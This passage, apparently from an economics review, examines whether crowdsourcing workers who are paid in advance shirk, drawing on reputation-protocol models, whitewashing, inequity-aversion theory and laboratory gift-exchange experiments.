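where w is the wage, e the cost of effort, r the interest rate and U the value of being unemployed. Jobs end for unrelated reasons at rate b, and employers catch shirkers at rate q. Economists call a wage above the market-clearing level, paid to get better work, an efficiency wage.

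The last term is a premium for not shirking. With e = 2, r = 0.05, b = 0.15 and q = 0.5, it is 0.8. If employers catch shirkers only a fifth as fast, it rises to 4. Poor monitoring therefore doesn't rule out a flat wage, but it raises the wage needed to prevent shirking.

If every employer pays the premium, more people want jobs at that wage than employers will hire, so some stay unemployed. The risk of joining them deters workers from shirking. With no unemployment, a fired worker could immediately find another job on the same terms, so no wage would stop her from shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that imperfect monitoring makes unemployment necessary in equilibrium. Strictly, though, dismissal only has to leave the worker worse off, which can happen without unemployment. A farm labourer with a permanent place may fear going back to casual work, and a highly rated freelancer may fear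 returning to beginners' tasks.

### The last job and the only job

The threat of losing future work fails if both parties know which job will be the last. Suppose there will be exactly ten jobs. On the tenth, the worker would have no future business to lose, so she would shirk. The requester foresees this and does not pay for the tenth job. Nothing she does on the ninth job can then affect the tenth, so she would shirk on the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier job, so the two never trade.

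The argument starts from a last job. If every job has some chance of leading to another, there isn't one, and the condition on δ applies with that chance included. Models of this kind usually assume that workers leave at random, as Zhang, Park and van der Schaar do, but real workers often plan when to leave. A student who knows that she will close her account on Friday has no reason to work on Friday's task, and the requester can't tell her from other workers.

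A worker who comes only once has no future job to lose, so her δ is effectively zero and the dominance proof still applies to her.

### Punishment by strangers

On a large site, a requester may never meet the same worker again, so she loses almost nothing if he refuses to rehire her. Other requesters have to punish her if she cheats, and they need to know what she did. Michihiro Kandori studied this problem in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), and the crowdsourcing designs in this section are based on his approach. Each member of a community carries a label that records past conduct, and strangers treat her according to that label, so she can lose by cheating even someone she will never see again.

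Earlier results on such norms mostly showed what a community could achieve if its members were patient enough, with δ close to 1. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar took the more practical approach of treating δ, mistakes and departures as given and looking for the rules that work best under those conditions.

### Zhang and van der Schaar's protocol

Zhang and van der Schaar apply this approach to the worker who is paid in advance. Their scheme, which they call a social norm protocol, combines a published rule of conduct with a rule for raising and lowering reputations. Each worker has a reputation θ, a whole number from 0 to K. A worker at or above a threshold h may take tasks and is supposed to exert high effort. The site suspends any worker below h. A period is the time a task normally takes, so each worker does at most one task per period.

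After each task the requester reports whether the worker solved it, and the site updates her reputation:

| Worker's reputation | Report of "solved" | Report of "unsolved" |
|---|---|---|
| Above h | Up one level, to at most K | Down one level |
| At h | Up one level, to at most K | Down to 0 |
| Below h | No task; up one level each period | No task; up one level each period |

A bad report is only a warning if the worker's reputation is above the threshold, but at the threshold it suspends her for h periods, while her reputation climbs back from 0 to h.

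The requester has already paid, so he gains nothing by lying in his report, but he also gains nothing by taking care over it. Even an honest requester can misjudge the work, so the report is wrong with a small probability α.

Let v(θ) be the discounted earnings that a worker with reputation θ can expect if she always follows the rules, and leave out the site's fee for now. Above the threshold, high effort gives her

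p − c + δ[(1 − α)v(θ+1) + αv(θ−1)],

and shirking once gives her

p + δ[αv(θ+1) + (1 − α)v(θ−1)].

She therefore works if

c ≤ δ(1 − 2α)[v(θ+1) − v(θ−1)].

At the top level, v(K) replaces v(θ+1) because the worker can't rise any further, and at the threshold, v(0) replaces v(θ−1). If this condition holds at every active level, nobody gains by shirking once. By a standard result in game theory, nobody then gains from a more complicated plan of shirking either.

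The simplest version has two levels, with K = h = 1. With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, an active worker can expect 28.7 and a suspended worker 25.8, a difference of about 2.87. The right side of the condition is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2.87, or about 2.33. This exceeds her cost of 2, so she works even though the punishment is only one period without a task.

A one-period suspension is enough to discipline a worker who can do the job and means to stay, but it is less effective against one who can't do the job. She returns every other period, collecting 5 each time, and is active about 51% of the time. With a five-period suspension, that falls to about 17%. Zhang and van der Schaar remark that their protocol automatically keeps incapable workers out most of the time, but this requires a fairly long suspension.

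### Why the top-rated worker is the most tempted

Zhang and van der Schaar prove that a worker with a perfect record has the least incentive to be careful, because each extra level of reputation above the threshold is worth less than the one before. One bad report suspends a worker at the threshold, but a worker at the top can receive one and keep her place.

Shirking can cost a worker at the threshold far more than it costs the top-rated worker. Suppose δ = 0.95, α = 0.05 and there is one warning level, so that K = h + 1. The site must then suspend workers for at least 43 periods to keep the top-rated worker from shirking. With a 43-period suspension, shirking costs a worker at the threshold about 44 in discounted future earnings. It costs the top-rated worker about 2.003, slightly more than the 2 she saves by shirking. If δ is 0.9 and there is still one warning level, even a permanent ban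 would not deter her.

Surprisingly, the protocol can also depend on mistakes. If α is too high, reports carry little information, and at α = 0.5 they carry none. But if α is zero, a warning doesn't deter shirking, because the level below the top is worse only in bringing an honest worker closer to being suspended by mistake. Without mistakes, she would never be suspended from either level, so v(K) = v(K − 1). She could shirk on one task, do the next one properly to regain her level, and shirk again.

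Zhang and van der Schaar state this lower limit on α as a general condition for a workable protocol, but under their own definitions it applies only if there is a warning level. When K = h, there is no warning level, so a bad report leads straight to suspension and perfect reports are an advantage. In the two-level example, setting α to zero raises a shirker's expected loss from 2.33 to 2.7. A site with accurate reports should therefore drop the warnings instead of making its reports less accurate.

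### How close the protocol comes to the full surplus

If everyone follows the rules, the protocol wastes surplus only when a mistaken report suspends an honest worker. A higher K reduces this waste by allowing more warnings, and a higher h increases it by lengthening each suspension. Zhang and van der Schaar show that the best design therefore has the highest K and the lowest h that still keep workers honest. They also show that, for a given δ and α, whether any design works depends only on the ratio c/p.

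With the example's numbers, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the two-level design is best. Workers are active in about 95% of periods (1/1.05), and the surplus is about 7.6 per worker per period, out of a possible 8.

Zhang and van der Schaar's simulations follow the same pattern. Welfare comes close to V − c when workers are patient and mistakes are rare. As the cost rises towards the price, the site can use fewer levels above the threshold, and eventually no design works. These simulations calculate what workers would do if they followed their own interest perfectly, so they are not evidence about how people behave.

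In another set of simulations, requesters also have reputations and may refuse to pay. With 800 requesters and 200 workers, a requester gets a worker only one period in four, and his discount factor is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for workers. As the price rises, welfare first increases because workers have more to lose, then falls as requesters do better by keeping their money. At a price of 10, equal to V, hardly anyone posts a task. The best price is higher when effort costs more or reports are less reliable, and lower when there are more requesters per worker.

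### Revenue and welfare

Zhang and van der Schaar find that welfare is greatest when the worker receives the whole price. But the site that runs the protocol may care more about its fees than about welfare, and it will then keep as much of the price as it can without making shirking worthwhile.

When the site keeps more of the price, future jobs are worth less to the worker, so the site has to make the suspension longer. The next table shows this trade-off for δ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and no warning levels. Revenue and surplus are averages per worker per period, and surplus includes the fee.

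| Length of suspension | Most the site can keep of each 5 | Time workers are active | Site's revenue | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 95% | 0.40 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 91% | 1.44 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 87% | 1.72 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 80% | 1.83 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 2.46 | 71% | 1.75 | 5.7 |

Revenue is highest with a five-period suspension. Workers then receive 2.71 for a job that costs them 2, and honest workers spend a fifth of their time suspended because of requesters' mistakes. The site gains 1.43 compared with the one-period design, but total surplus falls by about 1.2.

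The conflict can be sharper because the site collects its fee even if the worker shirks. In Zhang and van der Schaar's simulations, when the cost of effort is close to the price, the site earns most by giving up on good work and charging for transactions in which workers shirk. The simulations don't account for requesters noticing and leaving. Over most of the range of costs, though, the site earns more with a protocol that keeps workers honest.

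### When neither side sees the other's move

Ho and colleagues give both sides reputations from the start. Workers and requesters repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with randomly chosen partners. After each round, each reports what the other did, and a report is wrong with probability ε.

Their preferred rule uses two reputations, 0 and 1. A worker should put in high effort for any requester with reputation 1, and a requester should pay any worker with reputation 1. Following the rule gives a player reputation 1 in the next period, and breaking it gives reputation 0. A worker with reputation 0 must still put in high effort for a requester with reputation 1, who doesn't pay her, but one such job restores her reputation to 1.

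Having reputation 1 instead of 0 is therefore worth exactly one payment, P, to a worker and one completed task, V, to a requester. The worker compares the discounted loss of a payment with her cost, and the requester compares the discounted loss of a task with the price. Both follow the rule if

C/(δ(1 − 2ε)) ≤ P ≤ δ(1 − 2ε)V.

For C = 2, V = 10 and ε = 0.05, a δ of 0.9 allows any price from about 2.47 to 8.1. At a δ of 0.4, the worker would need a price of at least 5.56 and the requester would need one of at most 3.6, so no price works. The range disappears at a δ just below 0.5. In the simple repeated relationship at a price of 5, a δ of 0.4 was just enough, because only the worker could cheat and a single offence ended the relationship permanently.

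Ho and colleagues show that requiring more than one good job before restoring a reputation only narrows the range. If both sides had to follow the rule three times in a row, the range at δ = 0.9 would shrink to between 3.38 and 5.92. This happens because a user who has just lost her reputation already has the least incentive to behave, and delaying the reward weakens that incentive further. The simplest rule is therefore the best in this class, whereas Zhang and van der Schaar's designers have to tune K and h to the market.

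Ho and colleagues judge a design by the total amount requesters pay, since the site takes a share of it. By that measure, the best price is the highest possible, 8.1. Workers and requesters behave the same way at every price in the range, so the price affects how they divide the surplus but not its size.

If the site charges a fee, it does best by keeping about 69.5% of the 8.1. Of the surplus from a completed and paid job, the site gets 5.63, the requester 1.90 and the worker 0.47. This leaves no room for error. If reports are wrong 6% of the time instead of 5%, the worker needs 2.53 to stay honest but receives only 2.47, so she shirks. A designer who cared about getting the work done would choose a price well inside the range.

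Differences among workers can also make the rule collapse. Suppose workers' costs are spread evenly between 1 and 7, with δ and ε as before. At a price of 8.1, the 7% of workers with the highest costs shirk. This makes a good reputation worth less to a requester, so he will pay at most about 7.5. At that price 15% shirk, so he will pay at most about 6.9, and so on until nobody works. If every worker had the average cost of 4, the rule would hold at any price from 4.94 to 8.1. Ho and colleagues prove that evenly spread costs always make the rule collapse when the highest cost is too high for the market, and they note that the rule is much less fragile when costs are bunched around an average.

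### New identities and newcomers

A bad reputation deters a worker only if the worker has to keep it. Ho and colleagues point out that a worker on Mechanical Turk could get a new identity with just an email address. Computer scientists use the term "whitewashing" for dropping a bad record this way.

Suppose newcomers start in good standing in the two-level version of Zhang and van der Schaar's protocol. If a new account is free, a suspended worker can open one, so she loses nothing by shirking. A new account must cost at least 2/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 2.47, to deter her. The site could charge that much as an entry fee or make her prove who she is. Otherwise it has to treat newcomers no better than offenders.

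Ho and colleagues start every new user at reputation 0, so nobody gains by changing identity, but a newcomer has to do her first job unpaid. This keeps out workers who would take one advance and disappear, because nobody will pay them in advance. It also keeps out honest workers who want to do only one job. A new requester, similarly, gets no effort on his first task.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this distrust of newcomers in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They describe an arrangement in which newcomers accept poor treatment before they earn trust. They prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation as long as people can change their names freely. Honest newcomers are therefore distrusted because other people can start afresh under a new name.

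Zhang, Park and van der Schaar work out how well a site can treat newcomers while still preventing whitewashing, in which people take a new identity to escape a bad reputation. In their model, people do favours for one another without payment. Nobody changes identity if, for every reputation θ, the gain from swapping it for a newcomer's reputation K₀, v(K₀) − v(θ), is at most the cost of a new identity. In their simulations with four reputation levels, a favour is worth 10 to the recipient. Starting newcomers at the top level gives the highest welfare, but it prevents whitewashing only when favours cost little to provide. For costlier favours, the best starting level is 0. The higher the cost of a new identity, the higher newcomers can start. With the settings they use most, and favours that cost 1, an identity costing about 26 would prevent whitewashing under any norm, however generous to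 newcomers.

Turnover weakens the incentives even if nobody changes identity. If 10% of workers and 10% of requesters leave each period, Ho and colleagues' price range at δ = 0.9 narrows from 2.47–8.1 to 2.74–7.29. Workers who always shirk, whatever their reputation, lower only the top of the range. If they make up 30% of the workforce, the highest workable price is 5.67. At 40%, it is 4.86, so the example's price of 5 no longer works.

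### Later designs

*Game-Theoretic Design of Optimal Two-Sided Rating Protocols for Service Exchange Dilemma* (Lu, Xin and colleagues, 2017) studies a community whose members both request and provide services. There are no prices, so the design bears on payment in advance only indirectly. Besides serving badly, members can misbehave by repeatedly asking for help without giving any. The site lowers a member's rating if she serves badly or requests services more often than she provides them.

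This second temptation, to avoid serving, is harder to control. When a service is worth 1, costs 0.2 to provide and 0.4 to request, and reports are wrong 5% of the time, their condition requires a discount factor of about 0.50 to get good work from those who serve. Getting people to serve half the time requires about 0.87. A stricter rule, under which members help only those with a good rating, lowers the second figure only to about 0.85.

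Lu, Xin and colleagues also let the punishment depend on the member's current rating. After a bad report, the site lowers the rating, or keeps it low, with a probability it can set separately for members with good and bad ratings. In their simulations, the best policy is harsher on members who already have a bad rating. Most honest members have a good rating, so leniency towards members with good ratings limits the damage from mistaken reports. As in the earlier models, welfare comes close to the maximum when people are patient and mistakes are rare.

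Xie, Lui and Towsley (2016), in *Design and Analysis of Incentive and Reputation Mechanisms for Online Crowdsourcing*, deal with dishonest requesters differently. The requester hands the reward to the site when he posts the task and can't get it back. Two or more workers do the same job, and the site splits the reward among those whose work the requester judges best. He has nothing to gain from a false report, so only workers need reputations. If just one worker did the job, she would get the reward whatever she did and would make no effort, as in the one-shot game. Competition gives her a reason to work, but the workers duplicate each other's effort. With two workers, the example's surplus falls from 8 to 10 − 4 = 6.

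The site suspends a worker after a set number of bad ratings. Xie and colleagues find that if ratings are always accurate, this number must be one, because otherwise the earlier offences go unpunished, which is the same problem as with the top-rated worker. When ratings are sometimes wrong, a strict rule suspends too many good workers and the site loses fees, while a lenient rule forces requesters to offer much larger rewards.

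They estimated the trade-off from 150,297 programming jobs done by 9,592 workers on the freelancing site Upwork. They treated a worker's asking price as her cost and any rating below five stars as bad, and estimated that about 9% of top-level workers' ratings were bad. They also assumed two workers per task and a discount factor of 0.999. The rule that gets requesters the most work for their money bans a worker permanently after one bad rating. Since even good workers eventually get one, the site ends up with no workers and no revenue. The rule that brings in the most revenue allows 106 bad ratings and then suspends the worker for one period, but it requires a reward of 164 times the worker's cost.

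Between these extremes, a site could allow 13 bad ratings and then suspend the worker for six periods. The required reward is then about 2.02 times her cost. Requesters get 98.82% of the maximum work their money could buy, and the site gives up 4% of its revenue. These figures come from putting Upwork's ratings into the model. Xie and colleagues did not test the rule on Upwork's workers, and their data don't show whether the fear of suspension makes anyone work harder.

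## Third view: some workers repay an advance with effort

The dominance proof is valid for payoffs measured in money, since a worker who already has 5 gives up 2 by doing the job. But to conclude that she will shirk, we must also assume that she cares only about money. On the third view, many workers also care about how the requester has treated them, how their outcome compares with his, or what he expected of them. For some workers, these concerns can outweigh the loss of 2 even when the job is for a stranger, with no deposit and no prospect of more work.

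### Akerlof's gift exchange

The economist George Akerlof made an early case for this view in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982). He argued that effort depends on workers' norms about a fair day's work, and that firms may pay more than the market-clearing wage to influence those norms.

*Labor contracts as partial gift exchange* opens with the sociologist George Homans's study of young women doing a job called "cash posting" at an American utility company. On average they exceeded the firm's minimum work standard by 15%, though most neither wanted nor expected promotion. In Akerlof's explanation, people who work together grow attached to one another and to the firm, and they get satisfaction from an exchange of gifts in which they work harder than they have to and the firm pays them more than it has to.

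Shapiro and Stiglitz also predict wages above the market-clearing level, but their worker makes an effort because she fears losing the wage. On her last day she no longer has that fear, though she could still want to return a gift. The cash posters saw the same colleagues every day and had jobs to keep, so their conduct is weak evidence about a stranger on a website who does one ten-minute task and has had no time to feel anything for the requester.

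### Motives that could work between strangers

Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people want to be kind to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) explain in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that people in his model respond to the intention behind an act, which they judge by how fair a payoff it gives them. A generous advance is kind if the requester could have offered less. If the site's rules fix the price and force him to pay it, he has shown no particular kindness, so the worker has little to return.

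In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, Rabin's model allows the second player to cooperate even after the first has cheated, and it rules out cooperating only if the first player cooperated. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in experiments, people cooperate in return for cooperation but not after being cheated. Later theories of reciprocity avoid this problem.

Guilt depends on what the worker thinks the requester expects. Abel and Burger (2022), in *Choice over Payment Schemes and Worker Effort*, take this motive from work by Charness and Dufwenberg. Suppose a worker feels γ units of guilt for each unit by which she disappoints the requester. If he cares only about money and freely pays 5 for a task worth 10, he must think there is at least a 50% chance that she will do it. He therefore expects at least 5 from her, and she feels at least 5γ of guilt if she shirks. She works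 if γ is 0.4 or more. The motive is fragile because a worker who thinks the requester expects nothing feels no guilt about shirking.

Abel and Burger also cite Falk and Kosfeld for the idea that unconditional payment signals trust, which the worker may want to justify. On this account, she works because the requester trusted her without safeguards. Demanding a deposit or announcing inspections, as the first view recommends, gives her another reason to work but may take this one away.

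In Abel and Burger's model, a person who has received an unconditional payment does the task if

v + r + g + μ/2 > κ.

Here v is her interest in the task for its own sake, r combines reciprocity with the feeling of being trusted, g is the guilt she would feel at not doing the task, μ measures her concern for reputation, and κ is the disutility of the effort. The payment cancels, as the price did in the dominance proof, so it can affect her choice only by changing r or g. An anonymous worker with no interest in captioning pictures would do the task only if r + g exceeded 2.

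A worker who is purely altruistic chooses the same effort whatever the requester pays her. If she values each unit he receives at a, she works when 10a is at least 2. The price affects her effort only if she cares about how he treats her or how her payoff compares with his.

### Inequity aversion in the example

Fehr and Schmidt built their model on that comparison. They call the motive inequity aversion, a dislike of ending up with less, or with more, than the other party. If the worker's money payoff is x and the requester's is y, her utility is

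U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The parameter α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other person, and β measures how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that it is no greater than α because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. With β = 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person.

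At p = 5, high effort leaves the worker with 3 and the requester with 5, so her utility is 3 − 2α. Low effort leaves her with 5 and him with −5, so it is 5 − 10β. She prefers high effort if

10β ≥ 2 + 2α.

The 2 on the right is her cost of effort. The 2α is her resentment at doing all the work and still ending up with less than he does, so a worker who cares about fairness may shirk because the price is unfair to her.

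The number of workers who meet the condition depends on the mix of people. Fehr and Schmidt chose values to fit results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. For instance, a player with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the sum. The table shows the four resulting types and what each would do at three prices. If a worker declines the task, both sides get 0.

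| Share of workers | α | β | p = 4 | p = 5 | p = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | Shirks | Shirks | Shirks |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Shirks | Shirks | Works |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | Declines | Works | Works |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | Declines | Declines | Works |
| Requester's expected gain per offer | | | −2.4 | −1.5 | 1 |

*Supplement to "Fairness and Contract Design"* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2007) lists the second type's β as 0.3, which would make her indifferent at p = 5. The original paper lists it as 0.25. The results at the other two prices are the same with either value.

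No type of worker does the job at p = 4. Doing it would leave the worker with 2 and the requester with 6, which is too unequal for anyone who cares about equality. The two types with β = 0.6 would rather have no deal than take the money without working, so they decline, and only workers who are happy to shirk accept.

At p = 6, high effort gives both sides 4. The worker never earns less than the requester at either effort level, so α has no effect, and the worker compares 4 from high effort with 6 − 12β from low effort. Workers with β of at least 1/6 choose high effort. They make up 70% of workers, so the requester's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1.

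Raising the price above 6 doesn't make the worker more likely to do the job. She is then ahead of the requester whether she works or not, and the condition for working stays at β ≥ 1/6. The requester only pays more, and at 7 he breaks even. His best price in this population is about 5.56, the lowest at which the most envious type will take the job and do it, which gives him an expected profit of about 1.44.

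The value of the task also matters, though it had no effect on the selfish worker. At p = 5, the third type does a task worth 10 but turns down one worth 12, because the requester would end up too far ahead of her. Guilt could have the opposite effect, since shirking on a more valuable task may disappoint the requester more.

### The share of workers who must respond

Whatever the workers' motive, a requester who pays p in advance and gets V from a share s of the workers he pays expects a profit of sV − p per worker. He should pay first only if s is greater than p/V. At a price of 5, he needs more than half of them to do the job, and at 6 he needs more than 60%. Raising the price from 5 to 6 is profitable with the four types because the share of those who accept and then do the work rises from a third to 70%.

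A selfish majority removes the requester's expected profit. In their supplement, Fehr and colleagues simplify the population to 60% selfish people and 40% fair-minded people with α = 2 and β = 0.6. At p = 6, the requester expects a profit of 0.4 × 10 − 6 = −2. No other price is profitable, because with only 40% of workers responding the price must be below 4, and fair-minded workers decline at that price.

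With the original four types, a fall in V to 8 turns the gain at p = 6 into a loss of 0.4. Cutting the price to 5 splits the surplus equally again and gives the requester an expected gain of 0.6. If V falls to 5, no price gives him an expected gain. An equal split then requires a price of 3.5, but the cost of effort is so large relative to V that the second type also shirks, and the 40% who still exert effort yield an expected value of only 2.

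Fair-minded requesters are more reluctant to pay first than selfish ones. At p = 6, three workers in ten end up with 12 more than the requester. If he dislikes being behind with weight α, his expected utility is 1 − 3.6α, which is negative for every type in the table except the selfish one.

Fehr and colleagues conclude from their model that, in general, the person with less at stake should trust first. Suppose the worker works first and relies on the requester to pay her afterwards. A requester with β = 0.6 would pay 6, leaving them with 4 each. A selfish worker risks 2 for a chance at 6, so she works if more than a third of requesters would pay. A requester who pays 6 in advance needs 60% of workers to respond. If 40% of people on each side are fair-minded, a selfish worker therefore gains on average by working first, while a requester loses on average by paying first. Fair-minded workers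 would not work first, because they can't bear the risk of ending up 12 behind a requester who refuses to pay.

The p/V condition also assumes that the requester loses the whole price when a worker shirks. In an earlier experiment by Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl, the employer earned (126 − wage) × effort, with effort between 0.1 and 1, so shirking reduced his gain but could not cause a loss. Fehr and colleagues calculate that with these payoffs a wage of 85 is the most profitable, even if only 40% of workers are fair-minded. The employer expects about 18.9 at that wage, compared with 9.6 at a wage of 30.

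### Does the theory fit too much?

Avner Shaked, an economist at Bonn, thinks the model explains very little. In *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006), he argues that the theory places no limit on the mix of α and β in a population, so someone can choose a mix that predicts almost any outcome, from ruthless competition to full cooperation. He also objects to how Fehr and Schmidt chose their mix. The ultimatum results imply only that players who offer half have a β of at least 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt settled on 0.6. In later papers they replaced the four types with two.

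The conclusion in the running example does not depend on the choice of 0.6. At p = 6, a worker needs a β of only 1/6 to work, and in the model anyone who offers 40% or more in the ultimatum game has a β above 0.235. About 70% of players make such offers, so at least that share would work, whatever their exact β.

The change from four types to two is more damaging. It turns the requester's expected gain of 1 at that price into a loss of 2. It also reverses the prediction for a fixed wage in Fehr and colleagues' design, which has ten effort levels worth 10 each. A wage of 53 would get an effort of 9 from every type except the selfish one. With the original types, the employer would expect to make 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 − 53 = 13, more than twice what he could make by offering a low wage. With the simplified types, he would expect to lose 11. Generous fixed wages lost money in the experiments,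 which is consistent with the second calculation but not the first.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, reply that they never claimed the ultimatum results pointed to a unique mix of types. They simplified from four types to two because games with several stages are very tedious to solve with four, and they used the same two types in three papers. This answers the charge that they refitted the model to each experiment. But the simplification matters for payment in advance, because it puts the 30% of workers on whom the profit depends into the selfish group.

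Their better defence is that some of the model's predictions do not depend on the mix. For example, it implies that when several people compete to make an offer to one responder, the responder gets everything, however much they all care about fairness. An experiment could have refuted that. The model also implies that, whatever the share of fair-minded people, the best voluntary-bonus contract gets at least as much effort as the best contract with a generous wage in advance. Shaked finds this result obvious, since the bonus just adds a move in which the employer can share his gains, but it is still useful to a requester deciding when to pay.

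The two sides disagree more about this formula than about the third view. Shaked and his co-author Ken Binmore prefer to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt object that without a theory of which norm applies when, this account could fit any result. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) argue that experiments support inequity aversion well. In their rejoinder, *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked insist that the evidence for it is poor but accept that social preferences and norms are real.

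They add that in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, somewhat less than half of inexperienced players defect, but around 90% do so after about ten trials. These players may still care about fairness, since in Fehr and Schmidt's model a fair-minded player who expects the other to defect will defect too. A worker who already has the money doesn't face the risk that the other side will defect, so the decline in cooperation doesn't show that she would learn to shirk.

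### Whether the motives carry over to other settings

Even if the formula is right, a person's α and β may change with the situation. Fehr and Schmidt think the same person's dislike of inequality probably differs between personal matters with a friend and business with a stranger. They also cite evidence that people contribute more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". They suggest that the friendlier name makes players more optimistic about each other. That explanation can't apply to a worker who already has her pay, because the requester's actions can no longer affect her. If calling a task a favour makes her work harder, the name must have changed how much she cares about the outcome or what she thinks he expects.

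*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A worker with those values would do the job at p = 5. An earlier version of Nunnari's analysis reports that the estimates vary widely between individuals and between studies, and depend on the experimental task and the participants.

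A requester can't decide whether to pay first from mean β alone. Mean β is 0.315 in the four-type population and 0.24 in the two-type population, both within the earlier analysis's 95% interval of 0.212 to 0.366, but at p = 6 the requester makes money in one population and loses money in the other.

For the same reason, a worker who cares about others to some degree may still not repay an advance with effort. In the example, a worker with a β of 0.1 is not purely self-interested, but no price would get her to do the job. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a large review that purely self-interested people are a minority, but this does not show that most workers would repay an advance.

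## Laboratory evidence on whether workers paid in advance shirk

The three views lead to different predictions about how much effort a worker will make for a stranger who has already paid her, and a laboratory can create that situation almost exactly. In most of the experiments below, "effort" is a number that the worker picks from a printed schedule. A higher number costs her money and earns money for the employer. The experimenter therefore knows the cost of effort, c, precisely, which nobody does in a real job, but picking a number involves none of the tedium of real work.

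### The 1993 experiment

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, ran the first of these experiments, now known as gift-exchange games. Employers called out wage offers, and any worker could accept one. Workers outnumbered jobs, so competition should have kept wages down. A worker who accepted an offer then chose an effort between 0.1 and 1. She earned the wage minus both a fixed cost of 26 and the cost of her effort, and the employer earned (126 − wage) × effort.

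Andreoni works out in his lecture notes, *Trust Games Part 2*, that if both sides are selfish, the worker chooses an effort of 0.1 and the employer offers the lowest wage that covers the fixed cost. That wage is 30 because offers had to be multiples of 5.

The actual wage averaged 72 and effort averaged 0.45. Workers with higher wages chose higher effort, and neither wages nor effort tended to fall over the session. At those averages, an employer earned about 24, compared with the 9.6 they would have earned if both sides had been selfish.

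However, the workers' gift was fairly small. On the cost schedule that became standard in these experiments, an effort of 0.4 costs the worker 4, 0.5 costs 6 and full effort costs 18. A wage of 72 left her with 46 after the fixed cost, so average effort took about a tenth of her earnings. The worker in the running example has to give up a much larger share, 2 out of 5.

### What the workers were responding to

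Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, tested whether high wages simply reflected employers' generosity or workers' refusal of low offers. The same employers traded in one market where workers chose the quality of their work and another where the experimenters fixed it. Employers offered more than twice the workers' minimum acceptable wage in the first market, but tried hard to push wages down to the minimum in the second. They evidently paid well because they expected something in return.

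A session usually has ten or more rounds with changing partners, so workers might make an effort to keep wages high in later rounds. *Experimental Labor Markets and Policy Considerations* (Casoria and Riedl, 2012) surveys several relevant experiments. Brandts and Charness got similar results from sessions with one round and sessions with ten, so later rounds can't be the whole explanation. But Gächter and Falk found that workers responded more strongly to wages when they kept the same employer throughout. Brown, Falk and Fehr let employers rehire particular workers. Effort was much higher than in a version where everyone got a new identity number each round, in which workers mostly chose the minimum. Evidently, some workers who seem fair-minded when they could be rehired are making an effort to keep their jobs.

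Gary Charness tested whether it matters who sets the wage. In some sessions the employer chose it, and in others it came from a bingo cage or the experimenter. Workers responded to higher wages in all three cases. At low wages they made less effort if the employer had chosen the wage, but at high wages its source made essentially no difference. The high-wage result is hard to reconcile with Rabin's theory, since a wage that nobody chose shows no kindness. Inequity aversion fits that result better, while the low-wage result looks like resentment of a deliberately low wage. So a requester whose website forces him to pay a fixed price might still get some effort in return if the price is generous.

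### The effect of a payoff table

Most of the early experiments took place in Switzerland and Austria. In *How Robust is Laboratory Gift Exchange?*, Charness, Frechette and Kagel (2001) found that students at Ohio State University put in much less effort, and they traced part of the difference to one page of the instructions.

Their 114 participants played ten rounds, nearly always with a new partner. The employer earned (100 − wage) × effort, and wages could be as low as zero. All participants had the payoff formulas and practised using them. In some sessions the instructions also included a table of both sides' earnings at different wages and effort levels.

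| | With table | Without table |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 33.45 | 39.76 |
| Average effort (minimum 0.1) | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| Workers who chose the minimum in every round, or all but one | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| Employer's average income at wages above 50 | 7.89 | 19.63 |

An employer who offered nothing was sure to earn 10. When workers saw the table, employers did best at wages between 31 and 40, earning 18 on average, and at wages above 50 they would have done better to offer nothing. When workers didn't see it, employers did best at wages between 51 and 60. Moderate advances were therefore profitable in both versions, but generous ones were profitable only when workers hadn't seen the table.

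In the first and last rounds, Charness and colleagues found a clear link between wage and effort among workers without the table, but no significant link among workers who had it. They suggest that the table may eliminate gift exchange in a true one-shot game. That seems a little strong, since only 30 workers had the table, and a test on one round of their choices could easily miss a modest effect.

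Effort also rose towards the middle of the session and then fell. The 2001 draft treats this as a sign that workers were acting partly strategically, since employers cut their next offer after receiving little effort. But no single worker could have gained enough by keeping offers up to cover her costs. The abstract of the published version, *How Robust is Laboratory Gift Exchange?* (Charness, Frechette and Kagel, 2004), reports the time trends but not the remark about strategy.

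The kind of participant matters too. In an earlier experiment by Hannan, Kagel and Moser, Pittsburgh undergraduates who had a payoff table averaged an effort of only 0.20, while MBA students behaved much like the European participants. A worker on a crowdsourcing site sees the task and the price but no table of the requester's profits, so it is hard to say which version is closer to her situation.

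### Three contracts between strangers

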